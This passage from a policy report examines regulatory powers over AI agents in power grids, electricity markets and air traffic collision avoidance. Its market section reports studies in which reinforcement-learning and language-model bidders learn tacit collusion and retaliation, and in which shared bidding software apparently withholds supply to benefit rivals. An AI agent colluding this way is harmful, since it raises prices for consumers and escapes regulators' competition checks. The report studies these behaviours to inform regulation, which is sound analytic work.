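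The wording makes it hard for a firm to avoid registering by dividing up a campus. In the text circulated by Texas RE, NERC's regional enforcer in Texas, one site can include several buildings, and all the load it receives through "one or more points of connection" counts. But the loads of separate sites are not combined. Sixty data centres of 49 MW each would not have to register, even though, if they all had the same protection setting, they could drop 2,940 MW of load at once, almost as much as the first wave in Northern Virginia in July 2026.

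One argument for a size threshold is that several small sites are less dangerous than one big one. Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* quotes a NERC working group's view that several 100 MW loads may have less impact than a single 500 MW load. This holds only if the sites do not share a setting or an agent.

*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a presentation for the Texas grid operator, describes three draft standards as they stood in August. One of them, CLO-001, covers connection studies and data. It would require owners to supply the settings that control tripping and ride-through, along with the "expected use(s) or behavior(s)" of the computing equipment. They would have to update this information at least every 13 months and after any "qualified change", which the regional planning body defines. An agent could alter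 a site's behaviour without anyone touching the electrical equipment, and the planning body's definition would determine whether a new version of an agent counts as a qualified change.

CLO-002 would require owners to follow operating instructions from the grid's control rooms. Site operators would need a working voice link to those control rooms and staff trained to take spoken instructions. CLO-003 would require recorders that capture faults and breaker movements, and a process for coordinating protection settings. Coordinating those settings might have revealed the mismatch between the data centres' counters and the utility's reclosing controls in 2024.

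None of the three would have required the data centres to stay connected in July 2026. NERC left that requirement, known as ride-through, to a later set of standards, which would also cover how quickly a site's demand must return after a fault. The drafters still have to decide how to treat existing sites and whether cooling equipment must meet the same requirements as computers.

A later version of the August drafts passed its final industry ballot by mid-October with the 50 MW and 100 kV thresholds, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The requirements will become binding only if FERC approves them.

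FERC's July order did not explain why a consumer of electricity counts as a "user" of the bulk power system. The simplest argument is that a data centre drawing 100 MW from a 230-kV line is using that line in the ordinary sense, and section 215 covers "all" users. The section's purpose also supports this reading, since a sudden loss of demand can start the kind of cascade that Congress wanted to prevent. Steptoe adds a practical reason, citing the NERC working group's finding that large loads pose several serious risks that the firms already on the register cannot deal with. The American Public Power Association reported that NERC presented the work as part of its existing authority.

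An opponent could argue that "users" in subsection (b) of section 215 means firms that move or trade power over the network, because Congress called consumers "end users" in the subsection that divides up NERC's costs. But an end user is still a kind of user. A stronger objection is that subsection (i) limits NERC to standards "for only the bulk-power system", and a data centre's servers and backup supplies are not part of that system. States have also traditionally regulated sales to final customers.

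Data centre developers made similar arguments against PJM's 2025 proposal on large loads. They said it exceeded PJM's jurisdiction and treated them worse than other big industrial customers, according to Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025). Unequal treatment could also matter under section 215, because FERC may approve a standard only if it is "not unduly discriminatory". NERC can point to recorded events in which data centres and crypto mines disconnected from the grid together, but it would have more trouble explaining why a steel mill with equally sensitive electronics should stay exempt.

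The case for treating a large site on the transmission network as a user looks stronger than the case against. How far NERC can regulate equipment inside the site is less certain. If someone sues, FERC can't count on judges to accept its reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts must interpret unclear statutes themselves.

Grid operators can avoid this argument by putting conditions on large loads in their own tariffs, the terms of service that FERC approves under other sections of the Act. PJM filed its own proposal in November. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has proposed rules for loads above 50 MW, with extra requirements for those that include at least 25 MW of computing equipment (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). But a tariff covers only one operator's region,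 and developers can challenge its legal basis too.

### Three agents under the same legal test

To bind an agent under section 215, a regulator has to show that the firm running it is a user, owner or operator, and that the rule would help prevent instability, separation or cascading failure. It also has to get the firm onto NERC's register. The result depends heavily on where the agent's equipment connects, as three examples show.

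Suppose an American company gave a learning agent control of breakers on its 230-kV lines, much as State Grid Zhejiang has done on local lines in China. The company owns and operates part of the bulk power system, and the agent is one of its control systems, so NERC could set rules for the agent's behaviour with little legal difficulty. The company already has to keep certified staff on duty and run its lines within their limits. The main gap, a technical one, is that nobody outside the company has to review the agent under PRC-012 before it starts work if it falls outside the definition of a remedial action scheme. NERC could close that gap by revising the definition.

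A data centre's power management agent, such as Emerald AI's software, cuts the site's demand when the grid is short of power. If FERC approves the November filing, the owner and operator of a 100 MW site with a 230-kV connection will have to register. A control room's instruction would then override the agent's goal. The same registration would cover the backup systems that caused the Virginia events.

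Ownership complicates this because many data centres are shared buildings in which one firm owns the site and several tenants own the servers. A tenant's agent might change the site's demand by tens of megawatts by pausing computing jobs, but the tenant doesn't own the site and usually doesn't operate it. Under the August definitions, NERC would have to regulate that agent through the landlord, who may have no right to inspect it.

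An aggregator is a firm that controls many small devices and sells their combined output or flexibility. One with 10,000 home batteries of 5 kW each controls 50 MW, as much as a data centre at the registration threshold. If its AI agent switched all the batteries from charging to discharging at once, the balance of supply and demand on the grid would shift by 100 MW.

Section 215 is weakest here because the batteries connect to local distribution lines, which Congress excluded. A regulator could still argue that an aggregator selling into the wholesale market is a "user", since its commands affect the transmission network whatever wires they pass through. Nobody appears to have tested that argument, and NERC's register would exclude the aggregator anyway. NERC recently widened the register through a petition that created a new category for smaller generators. According to Mondaq's *NERC Proposes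 Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, the category includes solar, wind and battery plants of 20 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 20 MW) on lines of at least 60 kV, and standards were due to apply to them from 15 May 2026. But each of these plants feeds the grid at a common point, unlike batteries in ten thousand separate houses.

Federal regulators have so far dealt with small devices by collecting data on them. In February, FERC published a notice on a definition of "distributed energy resource" and new versions of NERC's data standards, which apply to companies already registered with NERC (Federal Register, 2026). Rules for the devices themselves come mostly from states and utilities, many of which use IEEE 1547, an engineering standard for small generators and batteries. The standard covers how each inverter responds to voltage and frequency but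 does not limit an aggregator's commands, so all 10,000 batteries could comply with it while following the same instruction in the same second.

### Where European and British rules reach further

The European Commission can adopt technical rules for the grid, known as network codes and guidelines, as EU regulations. These apply directly in every member state, and national authorities enforce them. Most of those relevant to agents date from 2016 and 2017. They leave many exact values to each country, where the grid company usually proposes a figure within a permitted range and the national regulator approves it.

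Britain relies on licences and contracts. Under the Electricity Act 1989, a firm needs a licence to generate, transmit, distribute or supply electricity, with exemptions for small ones. Licence conditions require the main firms to follow industry codes, including the Grid Code. Other firms that connect to the transmission network accept the Grid Code by contract.

| Agent | US, section 215 | EU codes and guidelines | Great Britain |
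|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission company's switching agent | Covered | Covered, through duties on the grid company | Covered, through the transmission licence |
| Data centre's power management agent | Covered from 50 MW and 100 kV, if FERC approves | Covered at new sites on the transmission network; on local networks, mainly if the site sells demand response | Covered on the transmission network, through the connection contract |
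| Home battery aggregator's agent | Not covered | Covered if the aggregator sells reserves or similar services to the grid company | Covered by market codes if it sells balancing services; licensing planned |

The EU's Demand Connection Code of 2016 already covers large electricity consumers. It applies to new facilities on the transmission network regardless of their size or what they use the power for, so a steel mill and a data centre face the same requirements. They must stay connected within set ranges of frequency and voltage. But the code mostly exempts facilities that predate it, unless they undergo major changes or a national regulator decides otherwise. It also lacks a general requirement for consumers to stay connected during the deep, very brief voltage dips that faults cause, which consumers in Virginia failed to do.

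EU rules cover much smaller generators than American rules do. The EU code for generators applies from 800 watts, about two solar panels, while the threshold for NERC's new category is roughly 25,000 times higher. Even household panels must gradually reduce their output when the grid's frequency rises too far or, in some countries, disconnect at staggered frequencies. The 2016 code exempted batteries, but in December 2023 ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency, recommended that the Commission extend the codes to storage, electric vehicles and heat pumps. Until the codes cover storage, a home battery's behaviour depends on national rules.

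The EU's System Operation Guideline also applies directly to aggregators when they sell reserves or redispatch to a transmission company. Redispatch means changing a plant's output or a customer's demand to relieve an overloaded line. An aggregator whose agent only shifts charging to cheaper hours sells neither service, so it is not subject to these duties, though its effect on the grid could be just as large.

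British law is weaker on data centres in one respect, because consuming electricity isn't a licensed activity. Ofgem, the energy regulator, therefore cannot attach licence conditions to a data centre as it can to a generator or supplier. The main sanction for breaking the Grid Code is contractual and can go as far as disconnection, which is poorly suited to a site that broke the code by disconnecting itself.

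Britain plans to go furthest in regulating the control of household devices. The Energy Act 2023 allows ministers to make load control a licensed activity. Under the government's 2024 plans, a firm would need a licence to control smart appliances in homes and small businesses, such as car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. Ofgem could then set conditions for the aggregator itself, wherever its customers connect. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add security duties for the largest load controllers, with a proposed threshold of 300 MW. A firm would reach that threshold by controlling 60,000 home batteries of 5 kW each.

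Ministers have also regulated the devices. Since 2022, new home and workplace car chargers sold in Great Britain have had to include a random delay of up to ten minutes by default, which owners can cancel, so that thousands of chargers do not switch on together when the price changes. The duty falls on the seller, so the government did not have to decide whether the firm that later controls the charger is a user, an owner or an operator of the grid.

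## Using market rules on agents that bid and trade electricity

Section 215 is about preventing blackouts, so a regulator that wants to stop bidding software from keeping prices high has to use market law, which lets it change the rules of the auctions in which firms sell power. The law's prohibitions are less useful because most of them apply to deception or secret agreements, and software can raise prices without either.

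### What an auto-bidder does

Auto-bidders are easiest to study in Australia's National Electricity Market, where the market operator, AEMO, publishes the bids. By 12:30 p.m. on the day before trading, a battery's owner sets up to ten prices for selling power and ten for charging. Those prices stay fixed for the trading day, but the owner can keep moving megawatts between them until each five-minute auction. The owner must give a brief, verifiable reason for each change, which is called a rebid. AEMO accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for every seller in the region.

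The auto-bidder decides how many megawatts to offer at each price. It bases this on price forecasts, the battery's charge level and the owner's settings, such as how much risk to take. It also estimates the value of waiting, since energy sold at 6 p.m. cannot be sold for more at 7. Fluence (2026) describes its product, Mosaic, as an optimiser that uses machine learning to forecast prices but must obey market rules, plant limits and the trader's instructions.

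Auto-bidding now produces the vast majority of rebids from batteries and renewable plants, according to the Australian Energy Regulator (AER). *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) uses public sources to identify the bidding software used by 42 large batteries. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic together run about two-thirds of these batteries' capacity. Fluence's share is 63 per cent in New South Wales, while Tesla's is 59 per cent in Queensland and 57 per cent in Victoria.

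### How two batteries can keep a price high

Suppose cheaper plants have sold all they can one evening and the region still needs 120 MW, which is 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) over five minutes. Two rival batteries, A and B, could each supply all of it. Both owners expect to earn $100 per MWh if they sell later instead, and a gas plant is available at $300 per MWh. The table shows each battery's profit in one auction, counting only what it earns above $100 per MWh.

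| Offers per MWh | Market price | A's sales and profit | B's sales and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at $110 | $110 | 5 MWh, $50 | 5 MWh, $50 |
| Both at $290 | $290 | 5 MWh, $950 | 5 MWh, $950 |
| A at $290, B at $280 | $280 | nothing, $0 | 10 MWh, $1,800 |

If there were only one auction, B would do best to undercut A, but another follows five minutes later. A's program sold nothing in the first, so it offers its megawatts at $110 in the next, and B has to match it. B gained $850 by undercutting but loses $900 in each auction while the low price lasts, so one round of retaliation more than cancels the gain. Once both programs have learned this, or their programmers have written rules with the same effect, both keep offering at $290. This is tacit collusion, in which firms keep the price high by adapting to one another without any agreement.

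Buyers lose far more than the batteries gain. A region drawing 6,000 MW uses 500 MWh in five minutes, so the extra $180 per MWh costs buyers $90,000, while the two batteries together gain $1,800. Most of the rest goes to other generators. Long-term contracts protect many buyers from such prices, but only until the contracts come up for renewal.

The price can also reach $290 through ordinary market power, without any collusion. If the region needs 180 MW, A cannot supply it alone, so B can offer at $290 whatever A does, sell at least 60 MW and earn at least $950, compared with $75 if both had offered at $110. A regulator can't distinguish this from collusion by price alone, because the price is the same in both cases.

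### Experiments with learning bidders

Research on this danger largely starts with Calvano and colleagues (2020), who let pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether the same thing could happen on a power grid. Four generators run by reinforcement learning sold power over a simulated network in 18 versions that differed in demand, costs and whether the lines had capacity limits. Each version ran for 100,000 auctions. Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level when the lines had no limits, and much higher when they did, because a generator faces less competition from distant rivals when the lines between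 them are full.

To separate collusion from market power, the researchers picked three suspicious cases and made one agent pursue immediate profit. In two of them, both with low demand, rivals cut their bids, which hurt the deviating agent, and later raised them again, the same retaliation as in the two-battery example. In the third case, the rivals barely reacted and the deviating agent kept its gain, which suggests plain market power. The researchers then retrained the agents with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit. The retaliation disappeared, as expected if it was part of a collusive strategy, but bids mostly stayed high. The limits on the lines therefore explain part of the high price even in the two collusive cases.

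Real markets would be harder for agents to learn than these simulations, in which demand and costs never changed. During training, part of the learning software could also see information from the whole market, which real competitors would keep from each other. Each agent adjusted only one number, the slope of its bids. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) criticises such simplified bids for weakening the conclusions of this kind of research. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that the simplification makes collusion harder to discover, so finding it anyway is stronger evidence. That isn't certain, because agents that adjust only one number may also be easier for each other to predict.

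Fewer studies cover language-model bidders in electricity. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) puts them in a simulated local market with ten buyers and ten sellers, where the utility's prices of 10 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour leave little room to raise the price. Studies of other goods suggest that collusion depends on the number of traders and whether they can communicate. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, language models reached collusive prices in small auctions without communicating, but competed normally as the number of bidders grew. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message each other and less under regulatory oversight.

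*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most such studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while the agents in most real markets differ more. Australia's battery market may be an exception, because rival owners there often buy the same bidding product.

### Evidence from real bids

Eschenbaum's working paper tests whether this shared software affects competition, using the bids of 52 Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026. Batteries on the same software in the same region tended to rebid at the same times. The correlation was 0.22 before July 2025, when AEMO began publishing how full each region's batteries were, and 0.35 afterwards. For batteries on different software, it was 0.05 or less throughout.

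Two programs with the same forecast would change their bids together even if each served only its own owner, so Eschenbaum also looked for profitable sales that batteries had passed up. Eschenbaum took megawatts that a battery had priced just above the market during the evening peak, lowered them to the market price in a replica of AEMO's dispatch software, and recalculated everyone's profits. In some cases the sale would have made money for the battery's owner but lowered the price for rivals using the same bidding software. Eschenbaum then estimated how much those rivals' profits seemed to count in the bids, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the owner's).

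For both Tesla's and Fluence's software, the estimate was at or close to 1 when the supplier ran about 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity priced near the market. Below 30 per cent there was no sign of the effect, and above 70 per cent too few batteries had different owners for a reliable test. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about A$5.5 million a year. That is very small for a national power market, but batteries make up nearly half of the projects waiting to connect.

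The most persuasive check replaced the same-software rivals with 500 groups of batteries with similar capacity but different software. None explained the restraint as well. Still, Eschenbaum could not see the owners' private contracts or the programs' code. In one of the Fluence results, an unobserved cost of only A$8 per MWh would explain the restraint equally well.

Fluence had told the AER in March 2026, before the paper appeared, that this kind of coordination was not technically possible. It said that Mosaic keeps each customer's batteries separate, so that a unit has no information about which others use the product, and that no two customers use it in the same way. Fluence has an interest in saying this, but its description of the software and Eschenbaum's result could both be right.

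Suppose a battery is selling *q* megawatts and each extra megawatt lowers the price by *s*. Selling one more megawatt then costs its owner *s* × *q* in lost revenue, and the battery should hold back if that loss exceeds the profit on the extra sale. Suppose also that five identical batteries run the same software and always sell at the same moments. Whenever one sells an extra megawatt, the other four do too, so the price falls by 5*s*. A program that learned from this data would estimate its own owner's loss at 5*s* × *q*, which is what one extra megawatt costs all five owners together. The five batteries would therefore hold back like a cartel, even though each program was designed to serve only its own owner and had no information about the others. Fluence lists an assumption about how strongly prices respond among Mosaic's settings, but there is no public evidence that this happens.

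### The Australian commission's dilemma

In 2024, AEMC staff warned about algorithmic collusion and described three unattractive options for dealing with it. They said that waiting for collusion to happen would be unacceptable, detecting it might be prohibitively expensive, and banning AI or pricing algorithms would sacrifice their benefits.

There is a good case against banning automated bidding. A battery has to revise its plans every few minutes, and Fluence says that doing this well, or even lawfully, would be nearly impossible without some automation. The case against waiting to regulate is weaker, at least for now. If Eschenbaum's estimate is roughly right, an elaborate scheme for approving bidding software could easily cost more than the harm it prevented. That could change quickly as the battery fleet grows.

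The claim about detection looks too pessimistic for shared software, since Eschenbaum tested for it using public bids and an open-source copy of the dispatch process. The hardest part was finding out which firms used which product, and a regulator could ask them. But the test only works when rivals share a supplier. To catch separately trained agents, a regulator might need an experiment like Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's, and it can't easily make a real firm stop bidding in line with its rivals to see how they react.

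The dilemma also leaves out narrower measures, several of which AEMC staff later recommended. One was to publish only the information that bidders need to bid efficiently. After AEMO began publishing more information in July 2025, bids made with the same software became more synchronised, but batteries also used their energy better. In Eschenbaum's sample of energy bids, the share of cases where a different bid would have earned the owner at least A$1 more fell from 21.7 to 8.8 per cent. Publishing less might weaken coordination, but it would probably waste some stored energy.

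The staff also wanted to make it easier for new competitors to enter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) offers some support for this from a simulated market for goods other than electricity. A written warning lowered language-model sellers' prices somewhat, and making the sellers expect to pay damages brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a competitor that set prices at random worked best, though real entrants do not set prices that way.

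### What the Australian regulator expects

Under the AER's August 2026 bulletin, operators are as responsible for automated bids as for manual ones, even if their suppliers are also liable. The AER expects bids made through a supplier, including through shared software, to be independent and to reflect each client's own plant, portfolio and commercial aims. It considers a system riskier if it sends bids straight to AEMO and the operator can't check or adjust them. The AER will accept automatic logs as records if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bid.

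The bulletin has no legal force. The AER can enforce the market rules, which include a ban on false or misleading bids. Firms that rig bids also face criminal or civil penalties under competition law. But these laws don't clearly require the independence that the bulletin expects. If Eschenbaum is right, an owner could choose its own settings, review every bid and still hold back in a way that benefits its rivals.

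The AER could make some of its expectations binding through a review of its rebidding guideline, which it had not yet amended when it issued the bulletin. That review covers the disclosure duty that Fluence opposes, which would require firms to label rebids made by an auto-bidder. According to Fluence, the AER has also suggested that firms certify, test and keep records of each bidding model. Fluence expects that many firms would label every bid, and notes that the AER can already request the records behind any bid it finds suspicious.

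Fluence is probably right that a yes-or-no label would reveal little. Naming the software supplier would be more useful, because the AER could then calculate each supplier's share of a region's batteries. Fluence also argues that regulators should judge bids by whether they comply with the rules, whatever technology produced them. That approach can catch a misleading bid, but not a harm that appears only when someone compares several firms' bids.

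### Europe's duties and the Spanish bots

The EU regulates trading software more directly. Since May 2024, Article 5a of REMIT, the EU's law against insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets, has required firms that trade by algorithm to notify regulators and have effective risk controls. They must set limits that prevent erroneous orders and disorderly trading, test and monitor their systems, and prepare for failures. National regulators can also ask them to describe their strategies and controls. Automated systems' share of the volume on EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, rose from 44 per cent in 2020 to 70 per cent in 2024, according to ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026).

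These duties are binding, but each firm can meet them alone. Bots from two firms could learn to match each other's high prices while passing every test and staying within their limits, because their trading would not look disorderly.

In 2024 the Spanish regulator, CNMC, sanctioned Neuro Energía y Gestión, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia for their use of bots in 2022 and early 2023. It applied an older part of REMIT, the ban on market manipulation in Article 5. ACER explains that the bots sent large numbers of orders to the exchange OMIE, and that most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and could not pass OMIE's basic checks. OMIE queued orders first-come, first-served. The firms allegedly meant to strain its computers so that their real sell orders would be at the front of the queue when new capacity on the link with France opened, and would match the highest-paying buyers. Bots with fixed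 logic could do this, and ACER does not say that these bots could learn.

OMIE introduced controls on bots in April 2022, months before the conduct in these cases began. In March 2023, as part of a wider rule revision, it began ordering the queue by price, so arriving first no longer guaranteed the best position. The change took effect at least 16 months before CNMC sanctioned any of the firms, and ACER describes their cases as open to appeal. The new ordering applied to every trader's bot and did not require anyone to prove a firm's intent.

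### Fault and tariffs in the United States

FERC can also punish a firm or change the rules for everyone. Its 2006 manipulation rule bans fraud and deceit in connection with wholesale electricity sales. FERC must show that the firm acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A program has no intent in law, so investigators would have to look at the people who designed it, approved it or saw its results. A firm that ignored logs full of fake orders could be reckless, while one that told its agent only to maximise profit, and had no warning of trouble, would have a better defence. The firms running the two batteries in the example would be harder still to prosecute, because an offer to sell at $290 is genuine and deceives nobody.

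Under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, FERC must replace a market's tariff rules if it finds them unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. It needs evidence that the rules are producing bad results, but it does not have to show that anyone was at fault or intended those results. Market operators can also propose changes under section 205. The new rules bind every seller in that market, but they apply mainly to the future and do not punish past conduct.

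A case involving JPMorgan's power traders illustrates the difference between the two approaches. From 2010, the traders used bids designed to collect extra payments that California's market rules allowed. The market operator changed its rules twice in 2011 to stop these bids. The manipulation case was not settled until July 2013, when the bank agreed to pay $410 million without admitting a violation. People devised those bids, but a learning agent rewarded for profit might find a similar loophole by itself.

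When too few sellers are competing, American tariffs already let the market's software replace a power plant's high offer with an estimate of its costs. The same rule applies whether a person or a program chose the offer. This works well for a gas plant with a known fuel price. But *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a battery's cost is what it could earn by waiting. An operator who won't sell a battery's power at $200 may be manipulating the price or may expect $250 an hour later. In the paper's simulations, concentrating batteries among fewer owners raised the owners' revenue at society's expense. Shared bidding software could have a similar effect without showing up in FERC's usual checks for market power, which look at who owns or controls the plants. A software supplier may do neither if its clients can override its bids.

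### What is forbidden and what remains lawful

The answer depends on how the price was raised as well as on how high it went.

| Conduct | Australia | European Union | FERC's markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or misleading orders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if the firm was at least reckless |
| Trading software without proper tests or controls | Non-binding guidance | Forbidden | No general FERC ban |
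| Rivals agreeing to keep prices high | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One firm holding back supply without deceiving anyone | Often lawful | Can be manipulation | Often lawful, but tariffs limit some offers |
| Rivals' agents learning to keep prices high | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, but FERC can change the tariff |
| Shared software holding back rivals' supply | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

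The EU's ban is wider than FERC's because it can cover keeping a price artificially high without a legitimate reason, even if the regulator can't prove intent. A regulator might try to use this against agents that have learned to collude, but each firm could reply that its agent was only responding to the market. Italian authorities had trouble even with conventional bidding. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) describes two partners in tacit collusion who were not charged with colluding because they had not communicated explicitly.

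When competing owners use the same software, their legal risk depends largely on what they know. Owners who use a supplier to exchange private plans or coordinate prices risk a cartel case in all three places. If they buy the same product without knowing that it holds back for their rivals' benefit, it is hard to say what they agreed to. Ignorance becomes a weaker defence once research like Eschenbaum's is public, because owners who keep using the software can no longer easily claim they didn't know about the risk.

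## Finding the legal power over agents in air traffic

Competing airlines must carry collision avoidance computers with an approved decision logic, whereas a bidding program may follow any strategy its owner likes within market law. In most cases, the airlines' decision logic is identical. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, counts at least 25,000 aircraft with the main system, TCAS II. Four companies sell it, all with the same algorithms for avoiding collisions and coordinating with other aircraft.

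TCAS II uses fixed logic. It is not quite an agent as defined here, because it chooses a manoeuvre that the pilots then normally fly by hand. But the rules give pilots little choice about whether to follow it, and some Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot.

### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Most aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers signals from ground radar. TCAS II sends similar signals from its own aircraft and receives the replies. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, a directional antenna gives its rough bearing, and the reply usually contains its altitude. TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006, two aircraft with TCAS II collided over Brazil after one aircraft's transponder had stopped working without its crew's knowledge, killing 154 people.

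The computer uses the replies to estimate the time to closest approach, *t* = *r*/*v*, where *r* is the distance between the aircraft and *v* is the speed at which it is shrinking. Two airliners 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at 710 knots have 36 seconds left. A light aircraft closing at 200 knots from the same distance has about two minutes, so time is a better guide to urgency than distance. If two aircraft are closing very slowly, the formula can give a long time even when they are dangerously close, so the logic also applies minimum distances.

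According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's account of the Überlingen collision, the system warns the crew of nearby traffic at 48 seconds when the aircraft is above about 20,000 feet. At 35 seconds, if the aircraft also look likely to be at similar altitudes, it issues a *resolution advisory*, usually an instruction to climb or descend. To choose between the two, the computer projects both paths and normally picks the one that leaves more vertical distance, avoiding crossing the other aircraft's altitude where it can.

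To keep both computers from picking the same direction, the first to choose sends the other a coded message over the transponders' data link. If it has chosen to climb, the message rules out passing above it, so the second aircraft has to descend. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. States issue these addresses when they register aircraft, so an airline can't buy or negotiate precedence. The pilots then have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, typically a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute.

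Safety studies cited in an FAA booklet on TCAS II found that the system cut near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number expected without it, but would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. These results depend on pilots responding to its instructions as its designers assumed, and on the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the instruction.

### From a treaty to a duty on each airline

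The legal authority starts with the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty under which the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards. Annex 6 specifies which aircraft must carry a collision avoidance system, and Annex 10 specifies how it must work. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Each member state must put the standards into its own law or notify ICAO of the differences.

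Much of the engineering detail comes from two non-profit bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which jointly write performance standards for the equipment. A manufacturer must meet those standards to have its product certified, so the regulator can bind every airline to one algorithm without writing it.

An EU regulation that applies directly in every member state imposes the duty on airlines. Amendments by the European Commission (2025) require turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers to have either version 7.1 of the TCAS II logic or a newer system, ACAS Xa. Owners of smaller aircraft need not fit either, but if they choose to install this class of equipment, they must use one of the two. The amendments exempt drones from the equipment duty.

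The United States acted earlier, after a 1986 collision between an airliner and a light aircraft over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Congress ordered the FAA to require TCAS II, and in 1989 the FAA told airlines to fit it by the end of 1991 to all passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats flying in American airspace, including foreign ones. Congress later extended the deadline to the end of 1993. The United States still accepts some older versions that no longer satisfy the European mandate, so the logic is not quite uniform worldwide. All versions must be able to coordinate with one another, however.

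The FAA's general powers are much broader than those section 215 gives FERC and NERC. Federal law lets the FAA make air traffic rules to prevent collisions between aircraft, whoever owns them, and counts drones as aircraft. The FAA can write these rules itself and does not have to show that an airline is a "user" of a defined network. Its authority also has no exclusion like the one for local distribution lines.

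### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a cargo Boeing 757 flying north from Italy and a Tupolev 154 flying west from Moscow to Barcelona were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and he was also guiding a delayed Airbus on another screen and radio frequency. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had left the controller without a visual conflict warning or working direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call him.

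| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Traffic warning | Traffic warning |
| 43 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 36 | | Starts to descend; TCAS II instructs it to climb | TCAS II instructs it to descend; crew complies |
| 29 | Repeats the order to descend | Crew acknowledges the order | |
| 22 | | | TCAS II instructs it to descend faster |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's call | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
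| 8 | | TCAS II instructs it to climb faster; descent continues | |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died. BFU found no sign that either TCAS II computer had malfunctioned. The Boeing had been about 50 feet lower, so the two computers issued instructions for it to descend and for the Tupolev to climb.

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb. The captain replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The controller's plan could have worked by itself, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by impact and the Boeing would have passed that far above it had it stayed level. The computers' plan would probably have worked too. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its computer.

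The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. Their operations manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a resolution advisory, but also described obeying air traffic control as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. ICAO's procedures for pilots preserved their "best judgement and full authority" in a conflict. ICAO's clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was in an attachment to Annex 10, which deals mainly with technical specifications. BFU listed these contradictory rules as a cause of the accident, alongside the controller's late instruction, the crew's response and the staffing in Zurich.

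Three months after the collision, the bureau recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. ICAO has since rewritten its procedures to require this unless it would endanger the aircraft, and pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. EU law imposes the same duty. American regulations allow pilots to depart from a clearance in response to an advisory, and the FAA tells them in its guidance to follow it.

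An ICAO rule already barred controllers from trying to change an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported a resolution advisory. But this depends on the controller hearing the report. The Boeing's crew made their report 23 seconds after the advisory. Both pilots talked at once at first, and another aircraft called on the controller's second frequency at the same time. BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories to the ground automatically.

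The computers might also have prevented the collision by reversing their instructions. The version on board could do this only if the aircraft had swapped places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart, and the two never met that condition because they were descending at almost the same rate. Engineers improved the reversal logic in version 7.1, in response to Überlingen and a near miss in Japan. RTCA approved the standard for it in 2008, and Europe required it on all the aircraft its mandate covered from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision. A shared algorithm may take that long to correct across a fleet, and until then all aircraft still running the old version have the same flaw.

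### Computing the decisions before take-off

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II largely by hand and adjusted them after simulations and incidents. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described what they wanted the system to avoid, assigned each outcome a penalty, and had a computer work out in advance the best instruction for every situation.

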